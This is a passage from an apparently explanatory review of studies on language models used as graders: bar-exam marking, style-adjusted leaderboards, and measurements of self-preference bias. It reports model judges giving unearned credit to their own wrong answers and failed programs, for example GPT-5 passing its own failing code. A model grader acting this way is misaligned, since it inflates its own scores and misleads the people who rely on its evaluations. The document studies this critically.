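| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three scripts, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's highest and lowest totals were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

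The widest gap was in the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, where the committee gave every script 0 and GPT-4o gave every script 28. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o was given the correct analysis but still largely overlooked such faults, so an answer key was not enough here. Checking a legal argument against a key is much harder than checking whether a total matches $280, because the judge must work out whether each provision exists and applies.

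Karp and colleagues describe the marks for language as broadly similar. That is true for GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose marks differed by one point, but Bielik's differed by half the scale. GPT-4o was stricter than the committee on at least one criterion, giving the construction of GPT-4.1's judgment 15 out of 20 when the committee gave it 18.

Polished prose could have earned some of the extra marks. The committee warned that GPT-4.1's script looked like a real judgment until one read it carefully, and its own members had at first thought it was one. Bielik's mark is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o gave its script 85, although the committee found it incomprehensibly terse and without proper legal terminology.

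A judge that gives high marks to almost anything would produce the same results, as would one that can't follow the legal analysis and gives credit wherever it notices no fault. Separating these explanations would require marking more scripts. Having GPT-4o mark a legally sound judgment would show whether it ever gives good legal analysis higher marks than bad. Having it mark GPT-4.1's arguments rewritten in clumsy prose, as in the matched-wording experiments, would show how much the writing affected the marks.

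Three scripts on one case also can't show how often GPT-4o makes such errors. The committee's marks may be flawed too. According to Karp and colleagues, the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one. One of these criticisms must be wrong. Either the committee made the mistake or the researchers introduced it when they summarised its comments.

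### Thai examiners who disagreed with one another

The Polish study reports a single mark from the whole committee, so it does not show whether its members disagreed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* by Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council independently marked the same 15 answers. These came from five scripts, each answering three questions on partnership and company law. Claude 4.6 Opus wrote one of the scripts, but the examiners did not know that any model had taken part.

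Twenty-six models then marked the answers out of 10. Like the examiners, they had the question, the official marking regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The table gives the marks for the three most disputed answers and the averages for all 15. It includes the three models the researchers studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
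|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.30 | 5.93 | 6.13 | 6.20 |

Answer C1 reached the right conclusions but didn't cite Section 1023/1, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith, which was decisive in the model answer. Under the regulation, a right conclusion gets 0 to 1 marks with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The regulation doesn't specify which range applies when the decisive section is missing. All three examiners and all three models identified the omission, but they disagreed about how much it should lower the mark.

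This makes it hard to say whether the models marked C1 correctly. Their average mark was 5.67, which is 4.67 above examiner A's and 2.33 below examiner C's. It is also within half a point of the examiners' average of 5.33, but none of the examiners would have given C1 that mark. Over all 15 answers, the three models look lenient by about 1.4 points if A is the standard, and slightly strict if B or C is.

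Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but can cover more than two markers. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 and 0.79. The examiners were about as consistent as the models on the other 12 answers, and most of the difference came from one gap in the regulation. The estimates are also rough because there were so few answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

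The models might also agree because they share a mistake or preference. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average mark of 5 or more, and none consistently followed A's strict reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.33, but it gave C1 a 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average tends to exclude judges that read the regulation as A does, although the regulation permits that reading.

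Agreement among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the model answer. Having the model answer may have made up for a lack of legal skill. When the models took the exam themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20. When they graded with the model answer, Grok's marks correlated with examiner C's at 0.75 and Claude's at 0.72, though Grok's matched examiner A's and B's less well than Claude's did.

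A judge's written reasons can sometimes explain a high mark. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8, and its comments consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete but the conclusion as correct. The high marks therefore look like leniency rather than a failure to spot the weakness. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its mark.

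Model judges did much better in the Thai results than in the Polish ones, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The Thai judges were newer and did not include GPT-4o. The Thai answers also ranged from very weak to very good, whereas the Polish committee failed every script it marked.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Some leaderboards try to remove the influence of style, often with regression. They estimate how much a judge's choices change with features such as length, then predict what the win rate would be if both answers were alike in those features. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does this for a model judge that compares each candidate with a baseline. Chatbot Arena's style control does it for human votes and adjusts for headings, lists and bold text as well as length.

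In its simplest form, the regression is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the candidate wins, *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, *b* is the estimated effect of that difference, and *a* is the candidate's strength when the styles match. Setting *d* to zero gives the adjusted win rate. Real leaderboards fit many candidates together and may use several style features.

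Suppose a candidate answers 200 questions, 100 with a list and 100 in plain text, and the baseline always uses plain text. The candidate wins 70 comparisons with lists and 50 in plain text, for a raw win rate of 60%. Let *d* be 1 when the candidate uses a list and 0 when it doesn't. The regression gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.85, so the adjusted win rate is 50%, which excludes the whole advantage associated with lists.

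Whether this adjustment is fair depends on what the lists contained. For Benjamin's books, a list might give the three subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, which helps the candidate add correctly and lets a reader check the sum. Another list of the same length might say "a clear method", "careful arithmetic" and "a final total". The adjustment takes away ten points that the candidate earned if it won because of lists like the first, but removes ten points of bias if the lists were like the second. The regression includes only whether an answer has a list, so it gives 50% in both cases. It also leaves in the effect of anything it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone.

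An adjusted score is still an average, and the verdicts behind it can change when the judge is rerun. The official setup for the newer Arena-Hard v2.0 uses Gemini 2.5 as judge with style control, and GPT-4.1 is an alternative. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 questions. When she reran the default prompt unchanged, the unadjusted overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the result changed on 21.2% of questions, for example from a win to a tie.

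Yorke also told the judge to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness. The overall score fell by 0.49 points, which could be chance. However, 26.9% of the results differed from those under the default prompt, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would produce. The new instruction therefore changed some verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Yorke did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the effect on their accuracy is unknown.

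## Self-preference measured against known answers

With an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge model was right to vote for its own answers. Suppose the judge compares its answers with another model's, on questions that exactly one of them got right. If it votes for itself more often than its answer was correct, some of those votes went to wrong answers.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

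Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define a judge's bias as its mean vote for itself minus its true win rate. A vote can be a plain choice, counted as 1 or 0, or the probability that the judge assigns to choosing itself. Let *Acc* be the true win rate, *L* the judge's mean vote for itself when it should win, and *U* its mean vote for itself when it should lose. The overall mean vote is then *Acc* × *L* + (1 − *Acc*) × *U*, and subtracting *Acc* gives

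bias = (1 − *Acc*) × *U* − *Acc* × (1 − *L*)

The first term, unearned credit, covers the judge's votes for its own answer when the rival's answer was right. The second, unrecognised merit, covers cases where the judge's own answer was right but it didn't vote for it.

A judge with *Acc* = 0.6, *L* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.5 has a mean vote for itself of 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Its bias is therefore 0.14, which is 0.20 in unearned credit minus 0.06 in unrecognised merit. If *U* were 0.15, both terms would be 0.06 and the bias would be zero, but the judge would still be wrong 12% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *U*.

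Even *U* can be misleading. A judge that flips a coin has *L* = *U* = 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − *Acc*. The formula gives a bias of +0.3 if the judge wins 20% of its contests and −0.3 if it wins 80%, even though it chooses at random in both cases. A positive bias can therefore mean just that a weak model is also a poor judge, which is a problem for several of the results below.

### How much self-preference was deserved

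Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of the same seven rivals. The rivals ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The questions were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programming tasks. The researchers checked the answers by matching the final result or running the code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning. If it chose a different winner each time, the researchers recorded a tie.

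Stronger models voted for themselves more often. Across all maths comparisons, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer 55.2% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 7.9%. Stronger models were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three subjects. To check whether the extra votes were deserved, the researchers looked at the pairs with exactly one correct answer. The table gives two results for five of the judges, each averaged over the seven rivals. The deserved share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer. The last column is close to *U*, with ties counted as votes against the judge.

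| Judge | Deserved share (maths / facts / code) | Chose itself when only the rival was right (maths / facts / code) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% / 33.3% / 53.4% | 32.7% / 30.1% / 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.5% / 69.4% / 77.2% | 56.9% / 63.6% / 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81.2% / 69.1% / 86.8% | 63.6% / 46.9% / 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% / 88.8% / 81.0% | 34.3% / 73.4% / 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.3% / 84.1% / 85.1% | 86.2% / 73.5% / 62.7% |

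Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified, but that these models tend to favor their own answers even when they are wrong. The researchers interpret the second finding as overconfidence that grows with ability.

A high deserved share does not necessarily mean that a model judges well. A judge that always voted for itself would have a deserved share equal to its true win rate, so a strong model could score well against weak rivals without comparing the answers. The share also depends heavily on the rival. When Qwen2.5 72B faced GPT-4o, only 45.0% of its votes for itself were deserved on factual questions and 40.0% on code.

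The last column has problems too. A strong judge is seldom wrong on a question that a weak rival gets right, so some of these percentages probably rest on a handful of cases, yet each rival counts equally in the average. In maths, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weakest rivals, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. On factual questions, the figure was 100% against the smallest Llama and 20.7% against GPT-4o. A fixed preference for its own answers wouldn't vary so much with the opponent. The variation may arise because a small model sometimes picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question for bad reasons, so it is marked correct even though a judge reading the reasoning sees a poor answer.

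Weak judges may also seem to show less self-preference because more of their verdicts change with the order of the answers and count as ties. Part of the increase in measured self-preference with model strength could therefore come from stronger judges giving the same verdict in both orders more often.

The published tables also conflict in places. In maths, one table shows Qwen2.5 72B choosing its own answer every time only Microsoft's Phi-3.5 was right, while another shows that every vote it cast for itself against Phi-3.5 was deserved. By the paper's definitions, these can't both be true if there was even one question that only Phi-3.5 got right. The general trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage because it appears across many models and all three subjects, though only weakly for code.

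The judges did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote out its reasoning on the maths problems, it chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 19.3% of cases, down from 56.9%. For Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, the figure fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. Reasoning helps most where a judge can find its mistake by working through the problem again, while a model that has a fact wrong may repeat it. Models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length usually did better still, but they were judging their own new answers, which contained different mistakes.

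### Other models as the standard

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used other models' verdicts instead. Its *DBG score*, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate they get from a majority vote of three "gold" judges. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

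An outside standard is necessary because it can reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. On 500 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers, so Qwen seems to favour itself by 2.3 points. But the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, for a DBG score of −2.2, and by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The gaps are small, since 2.2 points is eleven questions out of 500.

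Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the rival's, and let *b* be the judge's bias toward its own answer. The DBG score assumes that the judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ), so the score is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ).

The score, however, depends on the difference in quality between the answers, δ, as well as on *b*. If the two answers are equally good and *b* is 0.4, the judge chooses its own 60% of the time and the score is 10 points. If its own answer is much better, with δ = 3, the same *b* raises how often it chooses that answer only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A judge can therefore look less biased just because the answers it compares differ more in quality.

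Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had DBG scores closer to zero. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1. They suggest that larger models assess quality more fairly. But random voting would explain the 0.5B model's score almost as well. If the gold judges gave that model a win rate of 8% and it gave itself 50% by flipping a coin, its DBG score would be the difference, 42 points.

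This is compatible with the earlier finding that strong models are more likely to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong, because *U* covers only the contests a judge should lose, while the DBG score covers all of them. A strong model rarely loses, so its (1 − *Acc*) in the decomposition is small, and it can have a high *U* while overrating its own answers only slightly overall.

Using the gold judges as the standard is circular, because they are also language models with their own biases. The DBG score is the judge's error minus the gold judges' error. Suppose a candidate's true win rate is 50%, it gives itself 60%, and the gold judges share its preference for headings and give it 57%. Its bias is 10 points, but its DBG score is 3. If the gold judges were biased against its style and gave it 45%, the score would be 15. The subtraction removes any preference that all the models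 share, including much of what the matched-wording experiments found.

As precautions, Chen, Wang and colleagues limited the length of the answers and avoided testing models from the gold judges' own families, although they did test Gemma, which comes from Google, as does Gemini. They also had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of pairs and the gold judges did so in 66%, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. Two graders voting independently at those rates would agree on about 54 pairs, so kappa is about 0.43. The gold judges were therefore much better at estimating the overall win rate than at deciding a particular pair.

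### Twelve judges and rules that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues returned to checkable answers with newer models and rubric grading. For the criteria that an answer had in fact failed, they took the ratio

false acceptance rate for its own answers / average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' answers

Unrelated models are those outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient toward them as toward itself.

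Each of twelve models graded the answers of all twelve, including its own. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The researchers also used 177 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 criteria, each of which was whether a program would pass one particular test. HealthBench, the medical benchmark, has no answer key, so they used a majority vote of five judges. The table gives the ratios with their 95% intervals.

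| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
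| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
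| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only two clearly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 32 criteria that its own answers failed, 7 of which it marked as passed. If it had marked 5 as passed, the ratio would have been about 1.05. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models', so its ratio could not have been much higher than 1.04 however much it favoured itself.

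Each model's ratio also varies by benchmark. Both Llama models graded their own answers more leniently on LiveCodeBench and more harshly on HealthBench. Qwen 3 235B had one of the higher ratios on IFEval and the lowest on LiveCodeBench.

### Why a rare error gives a large ratio

GPT-5 has by far the largest ratio, at 20.15, but it was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Both can be true because of the underlying rates used to calculate the ratio.

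| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed their own failures equally often, but GPT-5's ratio is twelve times as large because it almost never passed other models' failures. Llama 4 Scout passed two thirds of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would have been below 1.5 even if it had passed all of its own. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, the denominator is small, and passing even a few of its own produces a large ratio.

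GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, but GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of those failures as passes. These false acceptances add 2.3 percentage points to its measured pass rate. It wrongly accepted about 25 failures from each unrelated model, which adds 0.4 points. A twentyfold ratio therefore amounts to an advantage of less than two points on this benchmark, though that could still decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

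The interval around 20.15 is probably too narrow as well. Pombal and colleagues resampled individual tests as if they were independent, but each problem has about 32 tests, and a judge that misreads a program is likely to misjudge it on many of them. If GPT-5 failed every test on the problems it got wrong, its 337 failures would come from only about eleven programs.

Pombal and colleagues also confirmed that a strong model's mistakes were harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the twelve judges graded with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. They then recalculated the ratios within groups of programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups that contained any of its failures, and fell to zero in the easiest. It also stayed above 5 when they counted only tests that both GPT-5 and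 a single comparison model had failed. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in one of the harder groups, so difficulty may explain more of its result than of GPT-5's.

The ratio can rise even when a judge makes fewer errors, which also matters for claims about reasoning. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low reasoning effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. For GPT-5, more effort made no consistent difference. Pombal and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't reduce self-preference on IFEval, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that it reduced the harmful kind. The two findings are compatible. If reasoning cut a judge's false acceptances from 36% to 15% for its own answers and from 36% to 10% for other models' answers, it would wrongly accept its own answers less than half as often, but its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.5.

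### Side by side or one at a time

Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats, using IFEval and the nine judges other than GPT-5 and Claude. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading or direct scoring, which were about equal. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked about all of them together.

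They suggest that a judge can more easily recognise its own answer when it sees two side by side. Their separate analysis of self-recognition is consistent with this, but the format experiment doesn't test it. The formats also differ in what counts as an error. When the researchers turned rubric marks into contests between models, at least 88% of the errors in a judge's own favour were losses that it had marked as ties. Usually the judge had just missed a broken instruction. In a direct comparison, the judge has to weigh the answers against each other, so a general liking for its own prose has more chance to affect the result.

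We don't know whether the pairwise result holds for stronger judges, because the researchers left out the closed models to save money. IFEval's instructions are also unusually mechanical, so a judge can check an answer for commas, for example, without comparing it to a second answer. In contrast, Son and colleagues' judges found planted errors far more often when they could also see the original.

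### A shift of ten points on medical answers

HealthBench criteria cover medical facts and subjective matters such as tone. To see how much self-preference could change a model's final score, Pombal and colleagues took each judge's score for a model and subtracted the score given by the five-judge vote. They then subtracted that judge's average difference over all twelve models to remove its general leniency.

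Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more than this baseline on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more. The other ten shifts were between −2.1 and +2.6, and five were negative. GPT-5's bonus would not have changed its rank, because the vote already put it first with 71.2, ahead of GPT-oss-120B with 63.0. But Gemma also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, and its two errors together nearly erase the 23.5-point gap between the two models.

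That second error did not involve Gemma's own answers, and other judges made similar errors. A judge can misgrade an unrelated model by as much as it misgrades itself. Qwen 3 4B overrated Llama 4 Maverick by 7.1 points, more than GPT-5 overrated itself.

The five-judge vote has the same circularity as the DBG score. Each of the five families had a member on the panel, so a judge's self-preference could affect the standard it was measured against. When the researchers left out the panel member from the judge's own family, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B had looked neutral partly because it was one of the five voters.

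The choice of comparison models mattered too. With only models of similar quality in the denominator, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Both ratios crossed 1, the threshold between favouring a model's own answers and grading them more harshly. GPT-5's ratio fell only to 1.38, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.71.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was worse in conversations testing communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that describe a fault. For communication, the odds rose about 6.5 times, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. For criteria that describe a fault, the odds rose only about 8%. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed no increase.

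### Repeating the same misunderstanding

GPT-5 passed its own failed programs far more often than other models' failed programs, but comparing its grades with the answer key doesn't explain why. It may prefer its own work, or it may have made the same mistake twice. For example, if a problem asks for the number of routes with *at most* three stops, a model might read it as *exactly* three and write a program for that. When it later grades the program, it may misread the question in the same way and judge the program correct.

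Such a judge would pass any program based on the same misreading, whichever model wrote it. But unrelated models more often make other mistakes, which the judge can recognise, so its ratio would exceed 1 even if authorship had no effect on its grades.

Sorting programs by difficulty doesn't remove this explanation, because the sorting uses the average accuracy of all twelve judges. A program can be easy for most of them and hard for the one that shares its author's misunderstanding. It also isn't enough that two programs fail the same test, since they may fail it for different reasons. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants accurate scores, because the model gets the same unearned credit either way. But it does affect the remedy, since hiding the author's identity or disguising the style wouldn't help a judge that has misread the question.

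## Self-preference tested with another model's equally wrong answer

A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is right. Roytburg and colleagues raise this objection to most earlier measurements of self-preference. The usual measure, *U*, is how often a judge votes for itself when it should lose, so it covers only questions the judge got wrong. A judge that can't tell which answer is better may guess, or rely on something superficial such as length. Either way, it might have voted for any model's wrong answer. The researchers compare the judge to a student who can't solve a problem and has to guess when it appears as multiple choice.

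They therefore check how the judge votes on the same question when the wrong answer comes from another model.

### Matching the answers and testing the difference

For each question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, the researchers look for wrong answers from other models to use as *matched control answers*. The judge compares its own answer with the rival's, then compares a control with the same rival answer. The prompts don't say which model wrote which answer. In each comparison, the researchers record the probability that the judge assigns to each choice, averaged over both orders of the answers to reduce position bias.

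Suppose a judge priced Benjamin's books at $295, its rival correctly answered $280, and a third model answered $115. If the judge votes for its own $295 with probability 0.7 and for the $115 with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.1. When several other models also answered wrongly, the researchers average the judge's probabilities of voting for these control answers before subtracting.

Four questions might give these results:

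| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |

The earlier method would report only the 0.65. The new one reports the excess, 0.10, and tests it with a paired t-test:

*t* = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √*N*)

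Here the standard deviation is 0.18 and *N* is 4, so *t* is about 1.1. A judge with no self-preference would produce a value at least that high about 18% of the time, so four questions are too few to tell whether this judge has one. With 100 questions and the same mean and spread, *t* would be 5.5, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the subtraction removes effects common to both comparisons. For example, if the rival's answer to one question is badly explained, the judge will vote against it in both.

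### Control answers got most of the same votes

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 pairs of answers, with 16 models as judges. They repeated four earlier experiments, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The other two were Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's study of news summaries and Mahbub and Feng's study of whether paraphrasing hides authorship. Most of the judges were Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024, along with the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

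The table gives some of the results. The researchers published the first and third columns of percentages, and the vote for the controls is the difference between them.

| Judge and test | Own losing answer | Control | Excess (points) | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
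| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, maths | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, so only the 19.3-point difference could be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues call the first column the original self-preference and the excess the updated one. These labels make it look as if Qwen's self-preference fell from 62.0% to 19.3%, but the first number is a voting rate and the second is a difference between two rates.

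Their headline figure is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. By their formula, this means that the judges voted for the controls 89.6% as often as for themselves, averaged over 50 results. Including the four omitted results on news summaries would raise the average to 93.5%. The average also includes percentages above 100, such as 167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, so it isn't a true share of self-preference. On the tests with answer keys, the judges' votes for themselves exceeded their votes for the controls by an average of about 2 points for maths, 4 for code and 7 for MMLU.

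Roytburg and colleagues use the same number differently in the conference abstract, where they write that the findings that stay significant cover 89.6% of the self-preference. In their summary for general readers, they claim that true self-preference was absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The tables support neither claim. The excess was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 results (39%), and about half of the results remained statistically significant. If no judge had any self-preference, about three of the 54 would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance, so there is still a good deal of evidence that some judges favour their own answers.

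Even "89.6% of measured self-preference" overstates what the earlier studies got wrong, because it treats all of *U* as the claimed effect. A judge that flips a coin has a *U* of 50% and would vote for the controls just as often. Removing that 50% corrects a bad baseline, but few people would have considered random votes evidence of self-preference.

The controls do help explain a result from Chen, Wei and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5 72B always chose its own wrong answers over the smallest Llama's right ones on factual questions. In the repetition it did so 99.6% of the time, but it also chose other models' wrong answers over the small Llama's right ones about 87% of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from underrating the small Llama's answers.

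### Which judges look most biased

The controls also change which models appear most biased toward their own answers. On the code test, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own failed programs only 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the eleven judges. But it had the largest excess, 10.3 points, because it voted for other models' failed programs even less often. On AlpacaEval's general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, which is close to chance, and its excess was −0.2 points. The 32B version voted for its own losing answers only 22.3% of the time, but its excess was 11.9 points.

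The models' order changes less on MMLU, where the same four models had both the highest voting rates and the largest excesses. Roytburg and colleagues give an example of reordering that doesn't match their table. They write that Llama 3.1 8B had the highest initial rate on AlpacaEval, at 49%, and fell to 3.2%, but the table gives an initial rate of 39.1% and an excess of 6.8 points.

Larger models still tended to show more self-preference, as in the earlier study. The three models with the most excess self-preference in maths were all Qwen2.5 models, led by the 72B version, but the 14B version had none.

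### Asking the judge to reason first

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 7B reasoned before its verdict, the rate at which it chose its own wrong maths answers fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. Roytburg and colleagues found little change, with a rate of 49.7% without reasoning and 46.6% with it. They used voting probabilities and didn't count inconsistent verdicts as ties, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

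With the controls subtracted, reasoning had mixed effects on the five judges they tested:

| Judge | Maths, without → with | MMLU, without → with | Code, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
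| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess fell in 11 of the 15 cases, but it rose sharply for two Qwen models in maths. Roytburg and colleagues write that self-preference rose on MMLU, but the excess fell there for all five judges. They may have meant the uncorrected voting rate, which rose for four of the five judges. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers slightly more often when it reasoned, but its votes for the controls rose much more, from 42.1% to 58.5%, possibly because a judge that reasons its way to the wrong option will then vote for any answer that gives that option.

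These comparisons are not very reliable because the samples are so different. Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU result is based on 58 cases without reasoning and 591 with it, so the change could come from a difference in the questions rather than from the reasoning.

### How good are the controls?

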